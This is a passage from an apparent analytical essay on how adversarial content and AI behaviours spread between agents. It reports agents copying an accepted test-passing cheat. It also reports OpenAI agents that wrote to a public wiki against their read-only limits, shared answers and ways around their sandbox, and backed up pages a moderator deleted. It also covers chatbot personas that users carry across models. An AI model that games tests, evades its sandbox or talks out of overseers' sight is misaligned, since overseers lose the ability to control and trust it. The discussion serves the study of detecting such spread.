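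#### Why imitation is not self-replication

Each cheat was code that an agent wrote to pass its own test, and the harness showed that code to other agents. Unlike a self-replicating injection or a mind virus, the code did not cause agents to pass it on. When Vaid had the cheating agent recommend its approach in the team chat, no more agents copied it than before.

Imitation therefore spreads only among agents that can read the shared record. They also need to have the same problem to solve. Within one conversation, exposure to an accepted cheat raised the cheating rate on the next problem from 32% to 70%. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so little of the effect carried over without the earlier context.

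An attacker could still exploit imitation by planting one bad example where a team of agents will see it. The example would contain no instructions for a filter to catch. The warning that stopped the mind viruses wouldn't cover it either, because the example wouldn't include a request to pass anything on. Specific warnings did help in Vaid's networks. When honest agents told their neighbors about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%.

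### Notes on a public wiki

In 2026, agents inside OpenAI began sharing information in a way the company apparently hadn't intended. Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters on September 4 that the agents had turned a little-used German wiki into a message board (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). OpenAI acknowledged the next day that its agents had used wikis this way, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026).

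The investigators' own account, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, describes about 18,000 posts on a wiki. The agents were working on timed research questions and were supposed to read the Internet without writing to it, but they found a way to write and first did so on this wiki on May 24. From mid-June they exchanged answers and ways around their sandbox restrictions. One agent posted such a method, and 14 minutes later another wrote that it had worked. When a moderator began deleting pages, agents made backups.

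Information clearly passed between the agents, and some acted on it. Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026) reports that agents used answers posted by others that had met the same questions earlier. But the investigators could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki, not their reasoning, and found no single message that made each reader copy it onward. The agents had similar tasks, so they had a reason to read the notes and leave more.

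This is probably why the wiki worked better than Moltbook as a channel between agents. The action viruses also spread by appearing useful. If an attacker had posted a harmful "solution" on the wiki among the real ones, some agents might well have tried it, although there is no report that anyone did this.

### Content that people carry between systems

People can also carry content from one AI system to another. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, describes chatbot characters, called spiral personas, that talk about spirals and consciousness and often form a close relationship with the user. Almost all began on ChatGPT, probably with GPT-4o. Users posted short prompts online, called "seeds", that bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also often moved a persona to another company's model, and Lopez found that the chatbot frequently suggested the move.

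In the comments on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez reports recording 115 cases on Reddit and guesses the total is between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. One commenter used a single text to recreate the same persona on Gemini, Grok, Claude and Kimi, but OpenAI's reasoning models drifted back to normal. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* adds that some users reply to each other with text pasted from their chatbots, so two AI systems in effect talk through them.

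Spread through users avoids several obstacles that stop a worm. The chatbot needs no email tool or access to another company's system, and a user who likes the persona will keep trying until the seed works. A warning in the chatbot's instructions wouldn't stop the user from posting the seed. But this route is slow, and an attacker has little control over it because each user decides what to copy and change.

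Some commenters object to the word "parasitic". Some argue that the users act willingly, out of what one calls misguided altruism, and that the chatbots mostly reflect ideas the users already had. Lopez replies that the term applies only to personas that harm the user, and that a user can act willingly and still be harmed. A follow-up essay, *Persona Parasitology*, points out that the discussion has been mostly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites predicts. The cases come from people who chose to post, so they can't show how often a seed fails. They are reasonable evidence that text can carry a persona across models with human help, but weak evidence that the chatbots drive the process.

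Some seeds may eventually spread without a person pasting them, if developers collect them from the web as training data. Papadopoulos and colleagues mention this route for mind viruses too, but didn't test it.

### Would anyone notice an outbreak?

None of these cases is a confirmed outbreak, in which adversarial content copies itself from agent to agent over several hops in ordinary use. As of September 2026, OpenAI hadn't seen one either.

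The lack of known outbreaks is more reassuring if the public would be likely to hear about one. Suppose you initially thought there was a 20% chance that an outbreak had already happened. Having heard of none should lower your estimate to about 2% if the public would hear about 90% of outbreaks, but only to about 18% if it would hear about 10% of them.

The higher figure seems right for the fast, conspicuous worm that Miessler imagines, but the wiki suggests a much lower one for anything quieter. The agents' posts were public, yet the Reuters report came more than three months after the first post. Once people knew what to look for, they soon found more. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a German researcher who gave the published data to an AI agent and found more sites within hours. By September 9, Von Arx's group had counted 23, according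 to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Von Arx told them, "We have no idea how much is out there."

Most messages between agents pass through companies' private email, chat channels and code repositories, which outside researchers can't see and the companies themselves may not monitor. If a payload spread through three agents inside one firm and stole a file, the evidence would be in that firm's logs, and its security team could easily mistake the theft for the work of a single compromised account.
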